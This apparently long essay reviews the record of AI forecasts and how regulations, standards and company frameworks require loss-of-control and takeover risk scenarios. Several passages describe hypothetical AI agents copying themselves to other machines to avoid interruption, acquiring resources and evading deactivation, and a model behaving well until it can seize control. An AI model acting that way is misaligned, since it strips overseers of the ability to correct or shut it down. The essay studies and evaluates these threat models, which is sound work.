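In 1967 Herman Kahn, who brought the word "scenario" into planning, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright reports in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. If "very likely" means a probability of at least 80%, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. They did better on computers and communication, where the panel judged about 80% of their forecasts correct.

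The futurist who writes the blog Hinesight found Albright's result sobering. His and his colleagues' forecasts had scored about 67% accuracy in earlier reviews, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his own predictions were exactly right. These higher figures could reflect generous self-grading or easier forecasts, so it helps to know who did the grading before comparing such percentages.

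*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts better than long-range ones. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to rely on expert judgement about AI several decades ahead.

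Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, although futurists are popularly thought to predict things too soon. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest, though the data didn't show why. Forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation before anyone could check them, but came true about as often as others.

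A forecast can also succeed without being accurate, as the US National Academies argued in 2010. If a health ministry predicts a shortage of nurses and then trains more of them, its prediction will turn out wrong because the ministry acted on it. People who warn about AI could make the same defence, but only if they can point to what somebody did differently because of the warning, since otherwise any failed warning could count as a success.

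### Experts and superforecasters

The largest test of forecasts about human extinction, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as "superforecasters", whom the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes as people with a record of accuracy over short periods. The tournament had 172 questions, and participants explained their forecasts and tried to change one another's minds.

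Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives for sharing the best arguments, didn't materially change either group's views.

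That is a poor result for anyone who expects further rounds of a Delphi panel to bring experts and sceptics together. Stubbornness may explain part of it, but participants also had little to lose by keeping their original opinions, because the questions can't be settled until 2100.

Short-range questions can at least show which group has been more accurate so far. By 2025, 38 of the 172 had answers. The table shows how likely each group had thought the AI results that actually occurred, as given in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

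| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Their score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Their score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts' forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

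The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide directly from the air that year as they actually did, while the superforecasters expected 32 times as much. The experts had predicted faster change than the superforecasters in AI too, but there it made them more accurate.

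Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts didn't beat the trend rule either, but it was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts, which supports the use of medians in Delphi panels.

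Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress, too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses forecasts from the AI 2025 forecasting survey that overshot the year's benchmark results, though its writer doesn't think this should change the views of forecasters as a whole much. Respondents expected the best AI system to score 88% on a coding test by the end of 2025, compared with an actual score of 81%. But they expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half of what the companies actually earned.

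The Forecasting Research Institute has since surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, asking among other things when AI systems would forecast better than superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of machine forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports median answers of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. Superforecasters, who had expected the least from AI in 2022, therefore gave the earliest date for AI progress in forecasting, their own field.

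### What 2026 looked like from 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, published "What 2026 Looks Like". The essay gives his best guess about AI for each year up to 2026, though he didn't claim to be confident of every detail. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by a reader of the essay, extracts 35 predictions for the first three years and grades their accuracy.

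| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Just over half of the predictions were right, and the proportion fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. One of the most impressive successes was an estimate of how much computation the largest training run would use by 2024.

Some predictions were vague. The essay's remark that "the hype is building" became a prediction that hype would build in 2022, which would have been hard to get wrong. To allow for such cases, the grader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something people generally knew, to 5, for a correct guess with no trend to base it on. Every prediction he marked as clearly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3.

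This is encouraging but rough evidence. The grader spent about an hour on the marking, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after showing them to Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Another reader might have divided the essay into different predictions and reached a different total.

Kokotajlo assessed the essay's accuracy in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had predicted that companies would move from making models bigger to letting them work longer, with several AI systems checking one another's output. He had also predicted American restrictions on chip exports to China, though his date for them was about two years late. He thinks he was partly lucky with the dates.

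His worst misses were about society and industry. He expected AI propaganda to push liberals and conservatives onto separate versions of the internet, and chip factories to open sooner than they did. He concedes that he was probably wrong about propaganda, but adds that its effect may be as large as he predicted without anyone noticing. That may be so, but an effect nobody has detected can't count as evidence that his forecast was right.

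Kokotajlo's supporters have sometimes been more generous. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", but then lists several things Kokotajlo got wrong.

### AI 2027, marked by its authors

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their own scenario's predictions for 2025 in detail. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast progress had been compared with the scenario. A value of 1 means progress was on schedule, and 0.5 means it was half as fast as predicted.

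The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company also reached the predicted valuation of $500 billion, but several months late.

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted. They averaged across categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI systems can do. Counting every prediction equally would have given an average of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging by category was reasonable, and to their credit, it made their own scenario look less accurate.

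The AI Futures Project's least reliable estimate is how much AI speeds up software research. After the team published its scenario, METR released a trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The team concluded that it had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. One of the graders explained on the blog Second Thoughts that progress on this measure came out at just 17% of the scenario's pace mostly because of that correction to the starting point, not because of slow growth afterwards.

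Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the predictions without numbers in short verdicts such as "seems fairly accurate", with no scale. They acknowledge that one long passage, about how companies train AI, was already true when they published it. They also predicted that AI in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They list this as a possible counterexample but leave it undecided, because users had encouraged some of the behaviour and the prediction excluded behaviour that users had encouraged.

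In August 2026 the AI Futures Project team graded the scenario again and estimated that the actual pace was roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo used about 75% in his own forecast. Part of the increase from the earlier estimate may come from a change in the questions, because the team had dropped some older predictions, including those about mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been disappointing. Its largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. The team wondered whether it had chosen the wrong survey to measure this, which is possible, though forecasters rarely question a measure that supports their predictions.

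The same update calls the section on mid-2026 "more of a miss", because the Chinese government doesn't appear to have merged the country's AI projects as it does in the story. The scenario also put China's best AI about six months behind America's. The version on the project's own site estimates the real gap at about 7 months, while a forum copy, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gives about 4. Both versions call the prediction basically right, so the grading is somewhat loose.

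By November the team was worried that its scenario had been too slow. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if so, AI is speeding up its own development by an amount that AI 2027 didn't expect until five months later. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up that large at less than 4%. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92.

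METR's figure is uncertain, since METR would not be surprised by a true rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The figure also measures something different from the August average, which included revenue and public opinion. AI Futures Project's forecasts of when AI would automate programming have moved a great deal, getting later during 2025 and then earlier again in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). All the forecasters now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows the work. It's good that they change their minds in public, but their next forecast will probably change too.

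### Marking the sceptics

Lists of failed AI predictions include many from enthusiasts. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. None did, which gives him a Brier score of 0.36. His error is easier to measure than Musk's because he stated a probability.

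Sceptics' forecasts should be judged by the same standard. The superforecasters were the more sceptical group on AI in the 2022 tournament, and they gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, which was a worse forecast than the enthusiast's 60%. It would be unfair to condemn them for one question, particularly since the four AI questions in the table are so closely related that a single surprise about AI progress could make the forecasts on all of them wrong.

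In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a critic of AI 2027 predicts that by the end of 2027 "nothing particularly scary" will have happened beyond the hype-driven fears of 2025, and that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". It is too early to judge these forecasts, but both are as vague as anything in the scenario he criticizes, because he didn't say what would count as scary or as meaningful self-improvement. The Hugging Face attack scared many people, and METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research, but he could reply that neither counts.

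The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on a published list by the end of 2025. Because he named the tasks, the number and the deadline, a grader only has to decide what counts as solving each task.

Graders can also make it harder for themselves to reinterpret a prediction later by stating what evidence would reverse each verdict. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) does this in grading an essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It finds three of the essay's major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge.

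### No resolved cases of takeover

A good record of forecasting AI benchmarks or revenue is weak evidence that someone is right about AI takeover. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

Even waiting until 2100 will do little to show who estimated the risk of human extinction from AI more accurately. If AI hasn't caused extinction by then, someone who said 3% in 2022 will get a Brier score of 0.0009, and someone who said 0.38% will get about 0.00001. That difference is too small to show that either was the better forecaster. If AI has caused extinction, nobody will be alive to score the forecasts.

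Claims about alignment in AI scenarios are similarly hard to check before anything dramatic happens, because a well-behaved model fits both the optimist's forecast and a takeover story in which the AI behaves well only until it can seize control. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* complained that graders can check benchmark scores but can't grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. That is slightly too strong, since tests and minor incidents can also reveal misbehavior.

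Kokotajlo told Collier that his success with the 2021 essay should count for something when people judge AI 2027, "not zero, but not infinite either". AI 2027 covers fewer years, which should make it easier to get right, but its later chapters depend on more technological leaps. They also describe how governments and companies respond to an AI that is outwitting them. Predicting those responses differs from forecasting revenue much more than forecasting revenue differs from forecasting benchmark scores.

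The reader who graded the 2021 essay had the impression that its technical claims were more accurate than its claims about society. AI 2027's clearest recent errors are also about society, as the public and the Chinese government both reacted less than the scenario expected. This matters for takeover scenarios because their last step, in which people fail to stop the AI in time, is a claim about society too. Two errors are too few to establish a trend, but they don't support the view that governments will act sooner in reality than in these scenarios.

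## Do official rules already require risk scenarios, and to what standard?

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most advanced AI models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Roughly, these are large-scale risks that come from what such models can do. The British and OECD scenario sets help governments plan, but the EU's rules may require companies to write scenarios themselves and keep a model off the market because of what they find.

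### Who has to follow the EU Code

The instructions on scenarios are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act. They may show that they comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The *Overview* says the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, inspecting models or ordering recalls. Companies that sign could still face such action, because following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

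Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The European Commission defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Like the UN panel's definition, this covers temporary losses of control as well as a takeover. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks and develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each one they identify.

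A signatory therefore must consider loss of control even if its managers think the idea is science fiction. They can still conclude that the risk from their own model is very low.

### From a scenario to a decision

Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent that manages other firms' servers. In one of the company's risk scenarios, a customer tells the agent to keep a website running no matter what, and the agent copies itself to another provider's machines so that nobody can interrupt the work.

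The company's staff first gather information about the risk. The Code suggests incident records, forecasts of general trends and "expert interviews and/or panels", but these are only examples, so the company doesn't have to run a Delphi panel. The staff then test whether the agent can copy itself and whether it tends to. Building on the scenario, they trace how this could lead to serious harm and estimate the probability and severity of that harm. If they find the risk unacceptable, the company has to reduce it before going ahead.

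The scenario affects how hard companies test their models. For misuse risks, testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario, so a company that imagines a teenager can run an easier test than one that imagines a well-funded criminal gang.

The rules also give companies a reason not to look too hard for new risk scenarios. A company can skip outside testing of a new model if it is similar to one the company has already found safe. One condition is that the company doesn't "reasonably foresee any materially different systemic risk scenario" for the new model, so considering fewer scenarios can make it easier to qualify. The new model must also score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and have no known changes that would materially increase the risk.

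### What counts as adequate

The European Commission defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing the risk. It sets no minimum number or length for scenarios. A sentence such as "the AI escapes and causes a disaster" would probably be inadequate, because nobody could design a test from it. On this reading, a scenario is good enough if it helps people investigate the risk, which is a different standard from plausibility.

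The Code requires risk modelling to be at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research and practice. This standard gives some guidance on cyberattacks, which security engineers have studied for decades, but researchers still disagree about how to model a takeover. METR offers companies a template with example wording for scenarios, and notes that the Code doesn't prescribe it. If several companies copied it, their scenarios would agree without anyone having confirmed them.

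A company may express its estimate of a risk in words, such as "probability: unlikely", so nobody can calculate a Brier score from it. The rules on timing are stricter. Each company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far, and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Anyone who sees those estimates can later compare them with what happened.

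When companies decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that accounts for factors including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This is sensible, but no such history exists for a takeover. Companies must also name foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their reasons for accepting the risk, and revise their report if one of these occurs. A serious incident involving a similar model can also require a revision, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face could lead other companies to revisit their scenarios.

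The Code requires independent evaluators to test the model in most cases, but it doesn't require them to review the scenarios. The EU's AI Office receives the full report, including the results of the risk modelling. The public gets a summary without sensitive commercial details, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. An academic who wanted to check all the signatories' scenarios, as Bareis and colleagues checked published papers, might have very little to read.

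The chapter sets a rather low standard for scenarios, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it a "minimum standard of practice" that may influence expectations in other countries.

### IEC 31010 and CWA 17145

Risk managers in many industries use IEC 31010, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission and the standards body ISO. IEC (2019) describes it as guidance on choosing and applying techniques for assessing risk. iTeh's *Risk management*, a catalogue summary of the standard, lists scenario analysis as one of these techniques. IEC's contents pages list the Delphi technique alongside brainstorming in an annex marked "informative", meaning it sets no requirements.

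According to the British standards body BSI, IEC 31010 compares the benefits and limitations of risk assessment techniques but makes "no recommendation" about how well any of them works in particular circumstances. So a company can't defend a scenario by pointing out that the standard includes scenario analysis.

PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, considers scenarios a good way to record assumptions and often the only way to deal with an unknown future. It also lists weaknesses: the assumptions behind scenarios without numbers are difficult to test, and many scenarios contain no surprises. Takeover scenarios usually do contain surprises, but their assumptions are difficult to test.

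The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) describes sets of scenarios with a best case, a worst case and an "expected case". Readers already tend to mistake the middle scenario for a forecast, and the label "expected case" encourages this, although IFAC also tells organisations to work out the assumptions behind each outcome.

The European pre-standard CWA 17145-2 covers ethics rather than risk in general. It is the second part of *Ethics assessment for research and innovation* (2017), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). CEN warns on the cover that it is not an official standard, and confirmed it in 2023 without changing that status. CEN explains elsewhere that such documents are quick to produce because they involve only people "directly interested in the subject". Brey took part in this one, and its procedure resembles his ATE.

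A research team starts with nine questions, such as whether its results could harm public safety or be easy to misuse, and scores each from 1 to 5 for likelihood and severity. The scores determine the size of the assessment. CEN suggests Delphi interviews and scenario writing only for large assessments. These are for projects with at least five ethically significant uses, at least one of which carries a serious risk. An assessment should preferably take 1% to 10% of the project's budget, which would be $10 million to $100 million for a billion-dollar AI project.

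This system doesn't suit a project with one catastrophic risk. If a team identifies a single significant use and gives it a 5 because people might lose control of the product, the project has too few problems to qualify for a large assessment, but its one problem is too severe for a small assessment. The team could sensibly choose the large assessment anyway, but CEN doesn't tell it to.

CEN's definitions also cause problems. It defines a scenario as a "predicted sequence of events that might possibly occur", which confuses scenarios with forecasts. It defines a Delphi survey as one that continues until the answers converge, but the engineers in the tunnel example could have converged on the wrong number of days. It also describes scenarios as among the most "popular and persuasive" foresight methods, which is a concern for anyone who thinks AI stories are already too persuasive.

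CEN is more demanding about independent review. An outside body should examine the assessment plan, and can reject it or ask about effects the team has overlooked. But later reviews mostly check documents and milestones, so a reviewer could confirm that a team had delivered its scenarios on time without judging whether they were credible.

### Threat scenarios inside an AI company

AI companies also use scenarios in their own safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, describes the usual approach in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Staff typically begin with the worst outcomes and can look for precedents, such as the Morris Worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, and the NotPetya attack of 2017. They should also state their assumptions about the skills and tools an attacker would need. All the Forum's listed members, including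 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have such a framework.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives scenarios a central role. It covers catastrophes from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta published the current version in April 2026 (Meta, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026).

In workshops, experts identify catastrophic outcomes and the "threat scenarios" that could lead to them. Meta then works out which abilities an AI would need for each scenario and designs tests for them. If a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario, Meta says it will release or develop the model only with safeguards it has checked. The tests give each scenario a measurable part, but they can support only some of its steps. For example, a test could show that a model can copy itself without showing whether anyone would stop it.

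Outsiders can check part of this work. Meta identifies threat scenarios in the framework and promises a "preparedness report" for each new release, with test results, safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. It may remove trade secrets, but says it will explain such cuts as far as it safely can. Outsiders can also run their own tests on any model Meta lets them download.

It is harder to check why the experts thought a scenario was credible, because Meta doesn't promise to publish the workshop discussions. Readers might never hear of a dissenter like the tunnel engineer who knew about the pumps.

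Meta brings in outside experts "where appropriate", but its own staff make the decisions. The Chief AI Officer oversees the whole process of assessing and reducing risk and can also approve a release. Meta has two other checks that are useful but not independent: an internal team reviews how the company manages risk, and the board supervises compliance.

### The documents compared

The table compares three of the documents. IEC 31010 doesn't fit into it, because an organisation could follow the standard without writing any scenarios.

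| | European Commission's Code | CEN's pre-standard | Meta's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several scenarios? | Scenarios for every identified risk, in an "appropriate" number | Different plausible futures, if a large assessment includes scenario writing | Threat scenarios in three areas |
| Stated assumptions? | Yes, about how people will use the model and when riskier ones will arrive | Not expressly, though the report should describe the methods | Not expressly, though Meta promises to justify its risk ratings |
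| Evidence for each step? | Not expressly, but modelling must use the information gathered | No, only advice to combine different sources of knowledge | Tests of the abilities a scenario requires |
| Independent review? | Of the model in most cases, but not specifically of the scenarios | Recommended for the plan and the process | Outside advice where appropriate, internal decisions |

The biggest gap is in the evidence row. Under any of these documents, a team could test an AI's abilities thoroughly and still assume, with little support, the two weakest steps in the takeover scenario: that the AI would keep its computers or that people would fail to respond.

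### What adoption can prove

Mitchell wrote in 2019 that speculation about superintelligence could not be a basis for policy, but European officials now use loss of control to decide what AI companies must investigate. Regulators evidently think companies can turn such a scenario into tests, estimates and decisions, and Meta's framework suggests that at least one large company agrees.

Requiring developers to consider a risk scenario doesn't make that scenario plausible. A city can require every hotel to plan for a fire on the third floor without evidence that any third floor is likely to burn. The Code also appeals to the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess completely, so its list can include risks whose probability is unsettled.

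Adoption is also not an entirely independent endorsement. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction, chaired one of the groups behind the chapter, just as Brey helped write a pre-standard that resembles his own method. Asking experts to draft rules in their field is reasonable, but critics of AI risk won't be persuaded by rules that reflect those experts' own concerns.

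They might learn more from the reports that companies now have to write. The takeover scenario would become less plausible if repeated tests showed that AI agents couldn't keep control of a computer once somebody tried to take it back, and more plausible if the agents often could. But the AI Office may be the only outsider to see many of those results in full.

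## Can critics and defenders agree on a test?

Companies' test results would do more to settle the dispute over AI risk scenarios if critics and defenders said beforehand what they would conclude from each result. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought people from both sides together to try this. The participants found a question that mattered to both sides, but its answer would do little to narrow their disagreement.

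### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried forecasters

In the institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters failed to persuade one another, and some readers suspected that they hadn't properly understood each other's arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller project designed partly to check this. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. The worried group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

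Over eight weeks, the participants debated on a forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

They estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and productive would not count.

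| Median forecast | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried forecasters | 25% | 20% |

Even at the end, the highest forecast from a sceptic was 2% and the lowest from the worried group was 2.4%. Six worried participants had lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk that spring, not to anything a sceptic had told them.

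Each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. The size of the gap is weak evidence about experts in general, because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly. How little the gap narrowed is more informative, because these people had moderators, plenty of time and hourly pay.

### Different centuries and different defaults

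The two groups disagreed less about the distant future. The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human wellbeing. The table shows the median forecasts.

| When a bad outcome happens | Sceptics | Worried forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
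| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.)

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. But this finding covers a longer period and a wider set of outcomes than forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the worried group's final median was more than 150 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes over the same period, it was less than five times as high. Some of the apparent agreement therefore comes from counting milder disasters, although the gap in percentage points before 2100 is larger for the wider set.

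Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. The median worried forecaster expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that companies or governments might decide not to use powerful AI widely.

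They also disagreed, in effect, about who bears the burden of proof. The sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted real demonstrations of danger before they would expect anything else. The worried group pointed out that extinctions have often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as the loss of large mammals on most continents after humans appeared, and wanted to know why AI would be different. One of them, whom the institute calls Yael, summarised the sceptics' view as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and the worried view as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". An outcome is conjunctive if several things must all happen for it to occur.

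Neither starting point is neutral. Slow change in the past is weak evidence about a technology without a close precedent, and the mammals, like Carlsmith's chimpanzees, had no part in designing humans. Multiplying more probabilities won't settle which outcome needs the longer chain of events. But each side can say what would change its view, even if they don't agree on a starting point.

### Warning signs named in advance

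*Artificial Canaries* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, proposed looking for early warning signs in AI to help people govern it democratically and ahead of time. The title refers to the canaries that coal miners used to take underground because bad air would affect the birds first.

Critics and defenders must both accept a sign before it can work as a test. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an article that lists three "canaries", or early warning signs, of human-level AI: systems that formulate their own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversation systems that can answer complex queries. Chatbots now answer complex queries, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. But a sceptic who never agreed to the list can say that driverless taxis are unrelated to the risk of an AI takeover.

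The institute's participants first tried to agree on a test. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible questions, most of which would have an answer by 2030. The participants made quick forecasts on the 33 most promising questions and each spent about an hour on a few of them. The question most likely to bring opponents closer together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 31 December 2030 that the best AI models could devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild".

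The table shows what this would mean for Yael and for a sceptic with the pseudonym Blake. Their disagreement on this question was typical of the 121 possible pairs.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR finds them by the deadline | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
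| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Yael's numbers fit together. A person's current estimate should equal the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is:

0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% ≈ 22.9%

This rule stops a forecaster from treating every result as confirmation. If a warning sign would make Yael more worried, its absence has to make Yael less worried. Barnett and colleagues called Yudkowsky and Soares's theory unfalsifiable, but that complaint doesn't apply to Yael, who has named a result that would count against the worried view and set a date for it.

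However, a positive finding would push Blake and Yael further apart. They would come closer only if the deadline passed without one. Allowing for both possibilities, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. That was among the best results for any question that would be answered by 2030.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% contributes 0.1% on its own. So sceptics can expect to change their minds very little without being stubborn. The median sceptic did say that a positive finding from METR would raise their estimate to 1%, ten times its starting value.

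The less successful questions show that an indicator needs a judge whom both sides trust. Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The median worried forecaster would cut their estimate of the risk to 6% if three of five named alignment researchers halved their own, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their estimates at all.

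Critics and defenders also need to agree on whether a given test result would mean more risk or less. Ten participants thought that world economic growth above 15% in a single year by 2070 would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Such growth might mean that AI had become dangerously powerful, or that people had learned to control powerful AI.

The institute also asked whether, by 2030, developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems after it had shown "power-seeking behavior". The system had to have cost at least $10 million, and the qualifying behaviour included hacking on its own initiative. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to meet that part of the definition, but it is debatable whether stopping the agents involved counts as disabling the system. The median sceptic gave a yes a 5% chance and, if the answer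 turned out to be yes, would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2%. These figures are rough, because participants spent about ten minutes on the forecast, but they suggest that a sceptic could be surprised by such an attack and still think existential catastrophe very unlikely.

### Experiments with machines that don't exist yet

METR can test what an AI does, but the last step in a takeover scenario depends on people failing to stop the AI. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025), published in Nature, proposes a way to study how people would respond in such scenarios. Researchers put present-day participants in a simulation of a future technology, vary one feature at a time, and measure how participants behave.

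The simulation can be a short written description, a mock app, virtual reality or a staged physical setting. In one study, people took orders from a humanoid robot boss, while an experimenter watched through cameras and made the robot's decisions. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people around the world made more than 40 million choices about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Earlier surveys had found that people thought driverless cars should save as many lives as possible, but wanted to buy cars that protected their passengers.

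Researchers could use the method to test the claim in Clymer's story that competition leads people to ignore warnings. Suppose they put 300 data-centre operators in a simulated control room, where an AI agent that manages a hospital's records starts copying itself to other machines. Half the operators learn that a rival will win the hospital's contract if the service goes down. If those operators take much longer than the others to shut the agent off, the researchers have some evidence for Clymer's claim. They could also test whether operators give an agent more access after a month of good behaviour, or whether operators check what it reports about itself.

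The experiment couldn't show whether a superintelligence would want to copy itself or could keep its computers, because the simulated agent only follows the researchers' script. Rahwan and colleagues recommend studying technologies that have at least a small working prototype, and moderate effects that appear soon. They think it is hard to design experiments around AI's "civilization-changing scenarios" and would rather break AI into narrower applications. Their advice supports studying the control room but not the world after a takeover.

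Even suitable experiments can mislead. People may predict their own reactions badly, the real technology may turn out differently, and society may change in the meantime. About 20 years ago, surveys asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve their minds, but the technology didn't develop in that direction. The Covid pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. In the control room, the operators would know that no patient could die, so they might shut the agent off sooner than they would at work.

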